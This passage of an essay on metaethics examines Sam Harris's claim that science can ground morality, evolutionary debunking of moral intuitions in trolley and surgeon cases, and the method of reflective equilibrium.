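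Harris replies that medicine is in the same position. No experiment proves that we should value health, yet medicine is a science, and people who don't care about their health haven't refuted it. Scientists also have to assume that evidence and consistency matter. This is a good answer to the view that a moral claim is baseless unless it can convince someone with no moral concerns.

But the analogy with medicine doesn't make the premise scientific. Champagne, in *My Life Gives the Moral Landscape Its Relief*, agrees with Harris that morality can be objective, but compares it to mathematics, which is objective without being a natural science. Science can show that a cave contains radon and what radon does to the lungs. If someone understands this and walks in because they want to die, no further discovery about radon will show that they are making a mistake. The analogy also doesn't establish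 that well-being is all that matters. Doctors presuppose that health is valuable, but medicine doesn't show that a smoker should value health above everything else, or which of two equally sick patients should get the only kidney.

Nagel, in *The Facts Fetish*, agrees with part of the argument. He thinks it is obvious that a world where everyone is as miserable as possible is worse than one where everyone is happy, and that it would be wrong to move us towards the miserable one. He compares this to the fact that elephants are larger than mice. He says some value judgements are simply true and don't need a physical fact to make them so. Harris compares rejecting the judgement to accepting a contradiction, but Nagel denies that it is true by definition. Nagel's version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the meaning of "bad".

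But nearly every moral theory agrees with the premise. Suppose two people are both at −10 in one world and both at +10 in another. Someone who cares only about total welfare prefers the second world, by 20 to −20. Someone who also adds 1 for every promise kept still prefers it, by 20 to −10, even if people keep ten promises in the first world and none in the second. Someone who gives priority to the worst off prefers it too. We can't use this comparison to decide which of them is right, because they all prefer the world where everyone is better off.

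To show that *only* welfare matters, Harris would have to show that nothing else makes a difference when welfare is equal. The choice between giving a treat to an unrepentant torturer or to an ordinary pensioner is a much better test of that, and most people's answer counts against his view. Nagel notes that utilitarianism's secular rivals also find the source of right and wrong in the lives of sentient beings. They disagree about what to do when those beings' interests conflict.

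Harris also argues that people who say they value fairness or obedience to God are really concerned about someone's well-being. Bill Meacham points out in his Philosophy Now review (2012) that Harris offers little evidence for this and at one point calls it a purely semantic claim. Harris then offers a thought experiment in which scientists painlessly give everyone a "firmware update" so that they all enjoy living in a peaceful utopia. He says anyone who had wanted something incompatible with that utopia would then see that they had been wrong. But a different update could make people delighted to sacrifice their happiness for great art. If an update could make people agree with either view, their agreement isn't evidence for either one.

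### Explaining the intuitions away

Defenders of the test can also challenge the evidence against it. If people's horror at the surgeon or footbridge case comes from something unrelated to moral truth, defenders may be entitled to ignore it.

In 2001 the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they thought about moral dilemmas. Cases like the footbridge produced more activity in areas linked to emotion than cases like the switch. Greene later argued that people refuse to push because of an alarm reaction that evolved when our ancestors could hurt each other only at close range, and that philosophers invent theories of rights to justify it. Singer drew a similar conclusion in 2005. He thought it can't matter morally that people could push each other to their deaths a million years ago but couldn't throw railway switches until recently.

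Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the brain scans contribute almost nothing to this argument. An emotional reaction can be reliable, as fear of a snake often is. The argument depends on the claim that physical closeness is morally irrelevant, and no scan shows that. We believe it because it seems true when we think about it, so the argument itself relies on a moral intuition. Berker also doubted that closeness explains the pattern. In one of Kamm's cases, five people sit on a giant turntable in a trolley's path. You can save them by pushing the turntable round, but it will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks you may push it, although you would kill the bystander at close range with your own strength.

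Greene answered in 2014 that experiments can still reveal what people are responding to, which they often don't know themselves. That seems right, and the finding that physical force lowers approval is a reason to put less trust in the footbridge verdict. That finding does less to discredit the verdict about the surgeon, because killing the young man by pressing a button that released gas into the waiting room would hardly seem more acceptable.

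The evolutionary argument may also cast doubt on too much. Harris objects that our logical and mathematical intuitions didn't evolve to find the truth either, so the same doubt would apply to all knowledge. But an ancestor who saw three lions enter a cave and two leave, and concluded that the cave was empty, was likely to die *because* the belief was false. It is harder to say how the truth of a moral belief would have helped anyone survive.

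This makes the belief that pain is bad an obvious target. Animals that hated injury avoided it and left more offspring, so we would probably believe that pain is bad whether or not it is. Sharon Street used such examples in 2006 to challenge the idea that moral truths exist independently of our attitudes. Guy Kahane argued in 2011 that utilitarians can't easily use such arguments against only their opponents' beliefs. If an evolutionary origin discredits the verdict about the surgeon, it seems also to discredit the belief that pain is bad, on which the welfare test most depends.

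Sidgwick said that nobody had traced his axioms to causes that tended to make them false. A modern sceptic needs to find only causes that would have made us believe the axioms whether or not they were true. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 that Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence survives even this challenge. Evolution explains why we care about ourselves, our children and people who might return a favour, but not why we should care equally about strangers. Nagel agrees that concern for all sentient beings has no obvious Darwinian explanation.

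But equal concern for everyone's good doesn't establish that pain is bad. For that, utilitarians usually appeal to experience, since anyone with a severe burn seems to know directly that the pain is bad. This reply is plausible, but utilitarians who give it concede that we can know something even when evolution explains why we believe it. A rights theorist can then say the same about the surgeon, though they have nothing as vivid as a burn to point to.

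### Reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers use a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in 1971, rather than look for a starting point that nobody could doubt. We begin with judgements about cases, made calmly and with nothing to gain, and look for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, we revise whichever we have less reason to believe, and continue until the principles and judgements fit together. In the wider version that Norman Daniels described in 1979, we also consider rival theories and other relevant knowledge, including what psychologists discover about the sources of our judgements.

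The surgeon's case gives us three claims that can't all be true:

- An act is wrong only if it lowers total welfare.
- Secretly killing the young man raises total welfare, compared with doing nothing.
- Secretly killing the young man is wrong.

The example stipulates the second claim, so our confidence in the other two can't add up to more than 100%. Someone who starts out 70% sure of the principle and 95% sure of the verdict has to give up 65 percentage points between them. The method doesn't determine how to divide the reduction, which depends on what supports each claim.

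The examples that support the principle, such as pain and illness, equally support the weaker principle that lowering welfare is *one* of the things that make acts wrong. The weaker principle is also consistent with the verdict about the surgeon, so on this evidence it seems better to drop "only" from the original principle. A utilitarian can answer that a single principle is simpler and that Hare's account of moral upbringing explains the verdict away. The strength of that answer depends on whether it also works for the sleeping intruder, the unseen watcher and the other awkward cases.

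Singer complained in 1974 that the method relies on judgements that may come from abandoned religions or outdated customs. Richard Brandt worried that making prejudices consistent still leaves people with only prejudices. A slaveholder, for example, could presumably reach an equilibrium. These are serious objections, but they also apply to the alternatives. Sidgwick accepted his axioms because they still seemed true after careful thought, but a person can hold a mistaken principle as sincerely as a mistaken view about a case.

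The method does not always favour common sense either. Norcross's speed-limit example gives people a reason to reconsider their first judgement about headaches and death, but nothing comparable in everyday life commits them to letting surgeons kill their patients.
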